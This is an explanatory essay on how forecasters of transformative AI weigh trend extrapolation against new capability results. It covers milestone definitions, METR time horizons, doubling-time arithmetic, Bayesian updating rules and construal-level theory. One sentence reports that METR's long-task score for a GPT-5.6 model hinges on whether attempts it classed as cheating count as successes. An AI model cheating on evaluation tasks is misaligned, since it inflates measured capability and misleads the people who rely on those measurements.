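# How forecasters of transformative AI reason about distant milestones

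## What timelines forecasters predict and what they reason from

An AI timeline is a forecast, usually a probability distribution over years, of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated milestone, such as doing every task a human worker does or taking over the work of AI researchers. AI researchers, trained forecasters, company leaders and bloggers all produce timelines, and governments and companies plan around them. Forecasters reason mainly from long-run trends, such as growth in the computing power used to train AI, and from what the newest systems have just turned out to be able to do. How they weigh these two kinds of evidence against each other is much less clear, as is whether the weighting changes when the milestone is decades away rather than months.

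### One forecast, taken apart

On November 10, 2026, the AI Futures Project, the research group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, published new forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). The group wrote that a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) would likely arrive during 2027, and gave a 35 to 65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, would arrive before 2028.

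SAR is the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers in the world without AI. This definition depends on a hypothetical choice, so no benchmark score can settle whether AI has reached SAR.

"Likely in 2027" loosely summarizes a probability distribution. The usual, more precise summary is the median, the date by which the forecaster thinks the event is 50% likely to have happened. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given SAR a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. But a median doesn't show how spread out the distribution is. In Brendan Halstead's model that month, an Automated Coder (defined below) had a 70% chance of arriving by January 2030 and a nearly 90% chance by January 2035. Halstead thought this was too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%. The median stayed before 2030, but the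 chance of arrival after January 2035 rose from just over 10% to 20%.

Finally, the November forecast assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown". In its August update, the AI Futures Project had already made its forecasts conditional on progress going as fast as is technically feasible, and admitted that its members had not previously been clear about whether they were allowing for things like government intervention. Someone who expects regulators to intervene could therefore predict SAR in 2035 without disagreeing with the group.

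METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) influenced the group most. METR is a nonprofit that tests AI models, and Anthropic makes the Claude models. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, and said anything from 1.3 to 3 times would be unsurprising. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From these figures, Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI had sped up progress 1.7-fold. In August, even their most aggressive distribution had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%.

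They then extrapolated trends from the new starting point. A straight-line projection of AI's "research taste", roughly its skill at choosing what to work on, put SAR at the end of 2027 or earlier. An exponential projection of how much faster staff say AI makes them work gave mid-2028. The forecast therefore combined a single new finding with several extrapolations. Outsiders can check the extrapolations more easily, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative.

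### The milestones lie years apart

Much of the apparent disagreement about timelines comes from people forecasting different things. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field for RAND, a policy research organisation, cites a large 2023 survey of AI researchers. In that survey, the median date was 2047 for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and 2116, 69 years later, for full automation of labor (FAOL).

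"Artificial general intelligence" (AGI) has no agreed meaning. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, compares three groups' forecasts. LEAP, a panel of experts and superforecasters run by the Forecasting Research Institute, uses a numerical definition, and its median forecast is 2050. The investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report* contains the prediction "AGI 2027" but doesn't define AGI, and Lee asks how anyone will score it. The AI Futures Project mostly forecasts narrower milestones, such as the Automated Coder, for which it published its April figures in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

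| Milestone | What it means | An example forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder (AC) | A leading lab would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding | Medians of mid-2028 (Kokotajlo) and mid-2030 (Lifland), April 2026 |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | A company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI | Likely in 2027, November 2026 |
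| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 35–65% before 2028, November 2026 |
| AGI, as LEAP defines it | AI beats top-10% experts on 90% of non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the human cost | Median 2050, spring 2026 |
| High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) | Unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | Median 2047, survey of 2023 |
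| Full automation of labor (FAOL) | Machines could take over every occupation completely | Median 2116, survey of 2023 |

The AC dates fall after the SAR date only because those forecasts were made seven months earlier. A single forecaster should put AC no later than SAR, since a company that can do without human researchers can presumably do without human programmers. HLMI requires more than TED-AI because it includes physical work and the machines must be cheaper than human workers.

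The gap between HLMI and FAOL is odder. If machines do every task better and more cheaply than people, they could presumably take over every occupation. The definition of FAOL in the table requires only that automation be possible, which conflicts with Sarma and colleagues' explanation that FAOL also requires economic deployment. Some of the 69-year gap may come from how people respond to the two questions. A question's wording can move estimates by ten to fifteen years even when the definition stays the same. Definitions also don't explain all the disagreement between forecasters, because people with similar training in the same organisation often reach very different conclusions from the same data.

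### Trend extrapolation

To extrapolate a trend to a milestone, a forecaster needs the current level of some quantity, its growth rate, and the threshold assumed to correspond to the milestone. The oldest choice of quantity is computing power. Compute-centric models project trends in hardware, investment and the computation used in training. Sarma and colleagues think these trends have real predictive value because they follow from the economics of hardware and large bets by investors. But compute is an input, so the forecaster still has to judge how much would be enough to reach the milestone.

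METR's time horizon measures output instead. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how it works. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks as fast as they can. For most tasks, the task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts. AI agents then try the same tasks, and for each agent METR fits a logistic curve to its chance of success against task length. With length on a logarithmic scale, the curve can be written as

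P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the time a human needs, h is the 50% time horizon, and β describes how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. At t = h the chance is one half. Setting P to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon, h × (1/4)^(1/β), which is always shorter. If β stays about the same from model to model, the two horizons grow at the same rate, and METR does find very similar trends for both.

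People often misread this measure. A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take humans, not how long the AI works, and agents are typically several times faster than humans on tasks they complete. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks of that length, so the AI doesn't have an even chance on each one. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and among tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours it always succeeded on around a third, always failed on around a third, and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks are also cleaner than most real work, and the human times are those of a new hire or contractor who doesn't know the project.

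The estimated growth rate of the time horizon depends on the year from which the trend is measured. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which uses 228 tasks, reports a doubling time of 196 days for the period since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. These are equivalent to growth of about 3.6-fold, 7-fold and 17-fold a year. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR's estimate for the period since 2023 was about 129 days by October 2026, with a 95% interval of 104 to 158.

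The growth rate of time horizons is better established than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, whereas a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Even a steady doubling can reflect quite uneven progress, because equal multiples may not be equally difficult to achieve. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

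The other widely used measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI. It combines many benchmarks into one score per model, using models tested on several of them to estimate how difficult each benchmark is. As Globaia explains, the scale is arbitrary, so only differences between scores are meaningful. Epoch fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. At 14 points a year, the 20-point gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 is about seventeen months of progress. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project put the best score at 161 and its growth at 15 points a year.

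Epoch AI compares the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) with the logarithm of the time horizon, which makes steady doubling look like a straight line, as the ECI already does. Neither measure has an established value that corresponds to the milestone. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that it is unclear what time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder (AC), or whether any finite one does, and it has started to also extrapolate coding speed-ups and company revenue.

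### Capability evidence

The simplest capability evidence is a single benchmark result. In January 2026, when the best model had a 50% horizon of about five hours, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest horizon would be 24 hours at the end of the year. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by December, but Cotraallowed for the possibility that growth had sped up. Within weeks, Claude Opus 4.6 was measured at about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called the January forecasts much too conservative, while noting that the 95% interval on the new result ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

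Individual results can be less reliable than that. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reports that METR's estimate for the model was 11.3 hours if attempts METR classed as cheating counted as failures, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes.

Forecasters also react to demonstrations, meaning work that impresses or disappoints them regardless of its score. Such a reaction can change the threshold a forecast uses. In April Kokotajlo cut the 80% horizon that AC would require from three years to one, which the AI Futures Project attributed to "the impressiveness of Opus 4.6". At his doubling time of four months, cutting the threshold to a third brings the date forward by a little over six months. The calculation extrapolates a trend, but the threshold changed because of an impression of one model.

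Evidence from AI's use at work is closer to what many of the milestones describe. The AI Futures Project cites surveys of Anthropic staff in which the reported coding uplift (the factor by which AI speeds up the work) rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Kokotajlo estimated only 2, partly because staff probably overestimate the uplift. Controlled measurements are rarer. METR's pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), gave researchers eight hours to speed up a training script with one of two Claude models, assigned at random. Those using the newer Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match the eight-hour result of those using Opus 4.6, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

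Evidence from work can also point the other way. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Some gap is to be expected because METR's tasks are so clean, but one this large is a real problem for anyone who reads the horizon as a measure of ordinary work.

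### How capable AI is in December 2026

AI systems now complete well-specified software tasks that would take a skilled person more than a working day. METR regards measurements above 16 hours on its older task suite as unreliable, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Anthropic's earlier Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but thought it unlikely, with some uncertainty, that the model could fully automate AI research and development. Models are weaker at tasks that require judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue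 on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Still, AI is already noticeably speeding up AI research at at least one leading company, and forecasts from a few years ago should be read with that in mind.

### Who makes the forecasts

Most forecasts from AI researchers come from surveys. These researchers know the technology, but building AI systems is a different skill from assigning probabilities to dates. Superforecasters are good at assigning probabilities, since organisers select them for their accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitics, but few of them work on AI. Members of the public answer some of the same questions as a comparison. Modellers, such as the AI Futures Project, write down equations and parameters, so readers can see which assumption produces which date. Commentators, a loose group that includes bloggers and company leaders, often explain their reasoning in the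 most detail but define their milestones least precisely.

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reviewed 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Todd, who is also a commentator, had argued in 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, but found that Todd's own forecasts had underestimated progress too.

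### Distance and slippage

When people say that the date of transformative AI keeps receding, they can mean either distance or slippage. Distance is the time between when a forecast is made and its target date. If both are asked on the same day, a question about 2050 involves more distance than a question about 2028. Slippage is a predicted date moving later as time passes, as when someone who said 2040 in 2020 says 2045 in 2025.

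The survey medians for HLMI show the difference between a forecast's date and its distance. The 2022 median was 2060, 38 years away. The 2023 median was 2047, 24 years away, so the date moved 13 years earlier. If the date had instead slipped by one year, to 2061, the milestone would still have been 38 years away and would have seemed permanently out of reach.

Researchers can study how distance affects reasoning by comparing how people handle near and far targets at a single moment, but detecting slippage requires forecasts of the same milestone from at least two moments, preferably by the same people. A forecaster could rely entirely on trends for distant targets without ever pushing a date back, or push a date back every year while looking only at the latest model.

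## How trends and new results should move a forecast

Before judging how forecasters handle near and distant milestones, it helps to know what a sensible forecaster would do. If a quantity grows exponentially, a short formula gives the waiting time:

time to target = doubling time × log₂(threshold ÷ current level)

The logarithm is the number of doublings still to go, so the formula just multiplies that number by the time each doubling takes.

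METR's 80% time horizon stood at 1.5 hours on April 20, 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). That month Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project put the doubling time at 4.5 months. At that rate, the horizon would reach 8 hours after 2.4 doublings, or about 11 months, in March 2027. It would reach 2,000 hours, roughly a working year, after 10.4 doublings, or about 47 months, in March 2030. Daniel Kokotajlo treats a horizon of that length as the threshold for an Automated Coder (AC). This calculation shows which inputs matter, but neither man bases his forecast on it alone, because the AI Futures Project's model also allows for AI speeding up AI research.

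| Assumption | Months to 8 hours | Months to 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 hours now, doubling every 4.5 months | 10.9 | 46.7 |
| The same, but 3.1 hours now | 6.2 | 42.0 |
| The same, but doubling every 5.5 months | 13.3 | 57.1 |
| The same, but each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | 10.1 | 29.9 |
| The same, but each doubling takes 10% more time than the last | 11.6 | 76.0 |

### A higher current level

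On May 8, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. If the forecaster puts 3.1 hours into the formula but doesn't update the date, both targets come about 4.7 months closer. That removes 43% of the wait for the 8-hour horizon but only 10% of the wait for the 2,000-hour one. It also slightly overstates the effect of the result, because the trend alone would have raised the horizon to about 1.6 hours in the 18 days that had passed. Only about 4.1 of the 4.7 months were unexpected.

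Errors in measuring the current level work the same way. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) suggests that 80% horizons should perhaps be about 20% higher, though METR found it hard to rule out anything from no change to 50%. A 20% correction shifts the forecast by 1.2 months and a 50% correction by 2.6 months, however far away the target is. The largest systematic error that ErnestScribbler considered, a factor of 2.3, shifts it by 5.4 months. These corrections matter only if the threshold refers to real working time. A forecast of the number METR will publish should use METR's own scale, including any errors in it.

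### Slope, curve shape and threshold

An error in the doubling time accumulates with every doubling, so it shifts distant milestones more than near ones. The AI Futures Project used a doubling time of 5.5 months before switching to shorter ones in April. Going back to 5.5 months would delay the 8-hour horizon by 2.4 months and the 2,000-hour horizon by more than 10. Defensible values span a wider range than that. Using METR's 196-day trend since 2019 instead of its 89-day trend since 2024 would delay the 8-hour horizon by about eight months and the 2,000-hour horizon by three years.

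The shape of the curve makes little difference to forecasts of near milestones but a large difference to forecasts of distant ones. If every doubling takes 4.5 months, the 8-hour horizon arrives after 10.9 months and the 2,000-hour horizon after 47. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the two horizons arrive after 10.1 and 30 months. If each takes 10% longer instead, the 2,000-hour horizon arrives after 76 months. The accelerating curve reaches an infinite horizon after 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months, slightly before the constant-rate curve reaches 2,000 hours.

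In AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland gave a 45% probability to exponential growth in the length of tasks AI can complete, 45% to faster-than-exponential growth and 10% to slower growth, before allowing for AI's help with AI research. His co-forecaster Nikola gave 50%, 40% and 10%. The argument for faster-than-exponential growth is that going from one-month to two-month tasks may take less progress than going from one hour to two, because an AI that can reason over long projects at all should be able to reason over longer ones.

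Past data can't settle which curve the trend will follow. METR found that an exponential fitted models released from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. METR also saw no slowdown, which is a reason not to fit an S-curve. But the early part of an S-curve looks exponential, so small differences in the data imply very different ceilings. Fithian found that difficulty for AI rises almost linearly with the logarithm of human time once tasks are longer than 30 minutes. This gives some support for treating each doubling of task length as equally hard, but only over the range that METR's tasks cover, and 2,000 hours is seven doublings beyond METR's 16-hour limit for reliable measurement.

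So the dispute comes down to theory. Kokotajlo defended acceleration with a toy model in an exchange with a physicist who commented on a post by the AI Futures Project. Suppose a person who works on a project for time t achieves h₀ + ht, while an AI achieves a₀ + at. The AI starts ahead (a₀ > h₀) but gains ground more slowly (a < h), so the person catches up at

t* = (a₀ − h₀) ÷ (h − a)

This catching-up time represents the AI's time horizon. As a rises steadily towards h, the denominator shrinks to zero and t* goes to infinity. The physicist replied that extra time brings diminishing returns and eventually none, that a finite system can't have an infinite horizon, and that chess programs kept improving at a steady rate long after they had passed humans. Kokotajlo agreed that the straight lines were oversimplified, but said curved ones gave the same qualitative result. He also accepted that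 someone could reasonably keep the exponential and lower the threshold instead.

The remaining input is the threshold. Doubling it always adds one doubling time to the forecast, whether the target is near or far, but distant thresholds are less certain. The eight-hour threshold is known exactly because the Forecasting Research Institute specified it in a survey question. For AC, the physicist thought a horizon of about one month might be enough. Kokotajlo said one year in April, having previously said three. Lifland's figure around the start of 2026 was 125 years. With 4.5-month doublings, these thresholds put AC about 31, 47, 54 and 78 months away. If each doubling is instead 10% shorter than the last, moving the threshold from one year to 125 years adds only eight months, not 31. A forecaster therefore needs a view on the curve to choose a threshold sensibly.

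For a target a few months off, the forecaster should mostly look at what the newest models can do. For one many doublings away, the forecast depends mainly on the trend's slope and shape and on the threshold to be reached, and evidence about those comes from long records and theoretical argument. A rational forecaster therefore relies more on abstract assumptions as the target gets more distant. Construal-level theory, a psychological theory about how abstractly people think of distant things, suggests that real forecasters do the same. If they do, that isn't by itself a bias.

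A new result can still move distant forecasts a lot if it changes the forecaster's estimate of the slope. Suppose someone had estimated the 4.5-month doubling time from just two measurements a year apart. Replacing the second measurement with the 3.1-hour result would cut the estimate to 3.4 months, bringing the 8-hour horizon another month and a half closer and the 2,000-hour horizon another ten months closer. That is a large change to base on one model, and someone with a longer record should move less. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt treats such surprises in roughly this way. Greenblatt updated only a little when two models released at about the same time beat expectations, since some models are bound to be big jumps, but updated more when the next release beat expectations again.

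### Why one result moves people in opposite directions

METR first published its time-horizon trend in March 2025, finding a doubling time of seven months over six years, with signs of something nearer four months since 2024. The blog post *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* argued that this was closer to evidence against the most aggressive forecasts, although many readers had taken it as confirmation that AGI was less than five years away.

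A forecaster who commented on the post thought both reactions could be right. Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance of AGI by 2027, and the commenter thought he was right to lower it a little. The commenter kept their own estimate at 20 to 25%, and thought someone at 10% or less should probably have raised theirs.

Under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, the same result can move two forecasters in opposite directions without either of them reading what they like into it. Suppose AI progress is fast, moderate or slow, and the chance of AGI by some date is 80% if it is fast, 20% if moderate and zero if slow. One forecaster gives these speeds probabilities of 50%, 40% and 10%, which implies a 48% chance of AGI by the date. Another gives them 5%, 20% and 75%, which implies 8%. Now suppose a benchmark result is six times as likely under moderate progress as under either fast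 or slow progress. After seeing it, the first forecaster should drop from 48% to 29%, and the second should rise from 8% to 14%.

Two forecasters can agree completely on what a result means and still revise their probability of AGI by a given date in opposite directions. This can happen when the result counts against both fast progress, which the first forecaster expected, and slow progress, which the second expected. It couldn't happen if the only hypotheses were "AGI by that date" and "no AGI by that date" and both forecasters agreed on how likely the result was under each. So the direction of someone's revision doesn't show whether they handled the evidence well, unless you also know what they had expected.

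In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Greenblatt estimated that time horizons had doubled about every 135 days that year, compared with 210 days historically. Although progress had been perhaps 50% faster than the long-run rate, Greenblatt's timelines got longer because they had allowed for more. At the start of the year, Greenblatt had considered much faster progress quite plausible, perhaps an 8-hour horizon at 50% success by the time of the post, and it hadn't happened.

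Greenblatt revised the nearer forecast more than the distant one. The estimated chance of full automation of AI research and development by the start of 2029 fell from 25% to 15%, while the chance by the start of 2033 fell only from 50% to 45%. Greenblatt saw a reasonable argument for raising the 2033 estimate, since another year of steady growth makes it safer to extrapolate the trend over a long period. Disappointment about the speed of progress outweighed that argument, but the same year of results can count against an early date and in favour of a later one.

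The data a person sees first can also affect their forecast. Another commenter on the METR post shortened their timelines after seeing a preliminary version that showed only the faster recent trend, then reversed most of that change after seeing the longer trend. The reversal was reasonable if the full data was a surprise, but anyone shown only the steepest part of a graph should already suspect that the rest is less steep.

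### Revisions a forecaster can foresee

If a result can come as a disappointment by being merely good, then the forecaster must have counted on good results in advance. The formal version of this idea is that today's probability should equal the average of the probabilities the forecaster might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is:

P(today) = E[P(later)]

If someone expects their probability to be higher on average next year, they already have a reason to raise it now.

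Joe Carlsmith's *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023) applies this to the probability of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI, but the logic is the same for "AC by the end of 2028". Carlsmith noticed that people became more worried each time a company released a better model, including people who had fully expected better models. Carlsmith reacted similarly to an April 2023 paper in which 25 AI characters lived in a world like that of the game *The Sims*. The paper made the idea that we live in a simulation more vivid and drew Carlsmith towards it, but added little evidence, since Carlsmith had already been almost sure that such demonstrations would come.

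As Carlsmith explains, it can be very predictable which way one's probability will move, though people often misstate the rule as forbidding this. Someone who is 99% sure who won an election is also 99% sure that tomorrow's newspaper will make them slightly more confident. The other 1% is the chance of a huge drop, which exactly balances the likely small rise.

Carlsmith's main example uses an imagined GPT-6. Suppose someone thinks it 80% likely that the model will be "scary smart", and would put the probability of catastrophe at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't. Their probability today should be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%, with an 80% chance of rising by 8 points and a 20% chance of falling by 32. But someone who imagines the scary-smart model from a distance may feel little and mistakenly guess 20% for that case, which makes today's figure 18%. When the model appears as expected, their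 probability jumps to 50%. This mistake could also lose them money. They might agree today to sell, for $30, a ticket that pays $100 in a catastrophe, with the sale going ahead only if the model turns out scary smart. If it does, they would have to sell for $30 a ticket they now value at $50.

Probability theory also limits how far forecasters should expect their estimates to move. The chance that a probability will grow x-fold can be at most 1/x, because otherwise that growth alone would push its expected future value above today's value. Someone who gives AC by 2028 a 5% chance should therefore think it at most 10% likely that they will ever give it 50%. Carlsmith's numbers failed a similar check. In 2021 Carlsmith put the chance of catastrophe by 2070 at 5% and the chance of the relevant kind of AI by then at 65%. Together these implied a risk of only about 8% once such AI existed, far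 lower than the risk Carlsmith expected to see in it at that point. Carlsmith soon more than doubled the 5% estimate.

A forecaster can still reasonably expect a small drift in one direction. Katja Grace suggested to Carlsmith the example of a boat on a river that has, with 80% probability, a waterfall two miles ahead. One waterfall in ten is deadly, so the passenger's risk of death is 8%. If there is no waterfall, a sign after one mile will say so. Most likely no sign will appear and the risk will rise by only 2 points, to 10%, even though the passenger will probably survive.

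Carlsmith also warns against applying the rule too rigidly. A forecaster whose old estimate was bad should drop it rather than adjust it gradually to look consistent. A later, closer view also isn't always better. Someone with a fear of flying knows that their estimate of the chance of a crash will shoot up once they're on the plane, but that gives them no reason to raise it now.

### Testing a series of forecasts

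An outsider can, to some extent, catch someone breaking the rule without knowing what evidence they saw. One commenter on Carlsmith's essay considered a person whose estimate swings between 20% and 30%. A rational person at 20% has at most a 2/3 chance of going to 30% next, and at 30% has at most a 7/8 chance of going back to 20%. The probability of ten complete swings is therefore at most (2/3 × 7/8)¹⁰, which is less than half a percent.

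Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, turned this idea into a general test. For a yes-or-no event with probability π, they measure uncertainty as π(1 − π), which is largest at 50%. They measure movement as the sum of the squared changes in π. For a rational forecaster, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. In any single step, movement minus the fall in uncertainty comes to

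(2π − 1)(π − π′)

where π′ is the next probability. Since π′ equals π on average, the whole expression averages zero.

The chance of two heads in two coin tosses starts at 25%, with an uncertainty of 3/16 (the probability times one minus itself). If the first toss is heads, the probability rises to 50% and then goes to 0 or 100%, for a total movement of 5/16, measured as the sum of the squared changes. If the first toss is tails, the probability drops to zero, for a movement of 1/16. The average movement is 3/16, which equals the initial uncertainty. A forecaster can therefore reasonably change their mind a lot, as long as they also become less uncertain.

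Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than 3,000 people who had forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. On average, their forecasts moved 20% more than their gains in certainty justified. People who moved too much on one event tended to do so on others. In large sports betting markets, movement and the fall in uncertainty were almost equal after the economists removed very rapid price changes. Excess movement suggests that people overreact to news or forget what they knew before, whereas too little movement suggests that they underreact or tend to confirm their earlier beliefs.

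*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found that people overreacted to weak signals and underreacted to strong ones, both in an experiment and in betting and financial markets. The study did not cover AI. But a single benchmark score is a weak signal about a milestone ten doublings away, and new scores arrive frequently, so it is reasonable to suspect that forecasters overreact to them.

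It would be hard to prove from published timelines that a forecaster is updating irrationally. Augenblick and Rabin's test needs many probabilities, given over time, for the same fixed event. Someone who starts at 50% and then keeps swinging between 40% and 60% adds only 0.04 of movement with each swing. They would need more than fifty swings to pass 2.07, the strictest cutoff the paper proves, at which an observer can reject rationality with 95% confidence. Many forecasters publish only a date, which is even weaker evidence. Augenblick and Rabin prove that for any sequence of changing expected values, there is a possible world in which a perfectly rational person would be likely to produce it. So an expected date that moves from 2027 to 2031 and back to 2028 doesn't by itself show that the forecaster made a mistake.

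A run of revisions in the same direction doesn't prove that a forecaster is irrational either. Another commenter on Carlsmith's essay pointed out that interest-rate forecasts in financial markets can seem to move predictably for years, and that this can happen when rational forecasters are learning about something that changes slowly. The pattern is obvious in hindsight, even though the next revision could have gone either way at the time.

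Forecasters can expect new data to make them more certain on average. When a reader asked the AI Futures Project whether another year of data should reduce its uncertainty about AC, the project replied that it should in expectation, "or else we're messing something up". But it said its uncertainty could easily grow if AC came to look further off, because the probability would then spread over more years.

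### When a date can rightly slip

The rule against foreseeable revision applies to the probability of a fixed event, not to the median date, which can move later every year without anyone having made a mistake.

Suppose a forecaster thinks that a milestone has a 5% chance of arriving in any given year, whatever has happened before. The chance that it still hasn't arrived after n years is 0.95ⁿ, which falls below one half in the fourteenth year, so in January 2027 the median is in 2040. If the milestone doesn't arrive during 2027, the forecaster faces the same odds in January 2028, so the median moves to 2041 and remains about 14 years away, as it will every year until the milestone arrives.

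This forecaster is 95% confident that the forecast date will slip next year, yet the probabilities are consistent. In January 2027, the chance of arrival by the end of 2040 is 51.2%. If the milestone doesn't arrive in the first year, that chance falls to 48.7%. If it does, the chance rises to 100%. The weighted average of the two outcomes is 0.95 × 48.7% + 0.05 × 100%, which equals the original 51.2%.

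The median date can even move later by more than a year for each year that passes. Suppose a forecaster thinks the yearly chance of the milestone is equally likely to be 10% or 1%. The median is at first about 17 years away. After ten years without the milestone, the lower rate looks much more likely, and the median is about 38 years away.

Even if forecasters of AI have repeatedly pushed back their dates, that alone wouldn't show that they reasoned badly. It depends on what they were reasoning from. The constant 5% makes sense only for someone who thinks a year of progress is no evidence of how close the milestone is, as if it depended on a lucky breakthrough. Under trend extrapolation, if the horizon doubles on schedule, then a year later the target is a year closer and the predicted date hasn't moved. A forecaster who extrapolates a trend, sees it hold, and still pushes the date back by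 a year must have changed something else, most likely the threshold.

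## Construal-level theory and experiments on distance and prediction

Forecasters can have good reasons to rely more on trends as a milestone gets further away. According to construal-level theory, they would do so even without those reasons, because people picture distant things more abstractly. If that's right, forecasters could reason differently about two AI questions that depend on exactly the same evidence, just because one feels further off. But the theory is much less well supported than it was ten years ago. No one appears to have run an experiment that varies distance or abstraction while people forecast AI, so applying the theory to AI timelines is an inference.

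### What the theory claims

*Temporal Construal* (2003), by the psychologists Trope and Liberman, argues that distance in time by itself changes how people think about an event, even if they know the same things about an event next year as about one tomorrow. A "construal" is a mental representation. A high-level construal keeps the few general features that make an event what it is, and a low-level construal includes concrete and incidental details. A lecture's topic is a high-level feature because changing it would make it a different lecture, while the hour is a low-level detail. The theory predicts that the further off the lecture is, the more people will think about its topic and the less about its hour.

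Trope and Liberman expected other kinds of distance to have the same effect. The theory now recognises four kinds of psychological distance: time, space, social distance (how different someone is from you) and likelihood (how improbable something seems).

They suggest that people learn the habit from experience, though they admit this part is speculative. The details of a distant event are usually unavailable, and there is usually time to think about them later, so it's sensible to start with the general picture. People then keep doing this when it no longer makes sense, for example when they already have all the details and can't change their decision later.

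In one of their experiments, students at Tel Aviv University chose assignments for a psychology course. The topics were either interesting or dull, and the reading was either in Hebrew, the students' own language, or in English, which was harder for them. Each student chose one assignment to start immediately and another to start nine weeks later. For the immediate assignment, students accepted a dull topic to get easier reading, but for the later one they accepted harder reading to get an interesting topic. Difficulty mattered less to them when it was nine weeks away, even though they had the same information about both assignments and a week to do each.

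### What it would mean for AI timelines

Suppose a forecaster knows how fast AI's time horizon has been doubling and has just seen a new model beat the trend. The theory suggests that, when asked what AI will be able to do next spring, the forecaster will think mainly about the new model, including what it got wrong and how soon its successor might arrive. When asked about 2045, they would think about growth in computing power, or about whether machines can in principle do everything people do, and hardly consider the new model. This shift differs from ordinary good reasoning because it should happen even if the new model is equally informative about both dates.

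The theory also implies that people may feel as sure about the distant future as about the near future, or even surer, because they leave out the details that tend to undermine confidence by bringing to mind ways a prediction could go wrong. This effect is hard to spot in AI timelines. The probability that AI will reach a milestone by 2050 can't be lower than the probability that it will do so by 2030, so a forecaster who is surer about 2050 isn't necessarily making a mistake. A researcher would have to look for distributions that are too narrow, or for too much faith in the theory behind the forecast.

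Construal-level theory also predicts that people give practical obstacles less weight when an event is further away. A forecaster picturing AI in 2045 may not think much about chip supply, regulation, or how long companies take to change how they work. As the date gets closer, these obstacles become harder to ignore and the forecaster may push the date back, which is one possible cause of slippage. Trope and Liberman also offer an explanation for why people might not learn from past slippage. If people give too little weight to difficulty when they think about distant projects, learning that the last project was harder than expected won't help much, because they will underweight that information too.

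But the theory doesn't imply that abstract thinking generally makes predicted dates too early. Someone whose general picture of AI is exponential growth will probably choose an early date, while someone who pictures a field that always promises too much will choose a late one.

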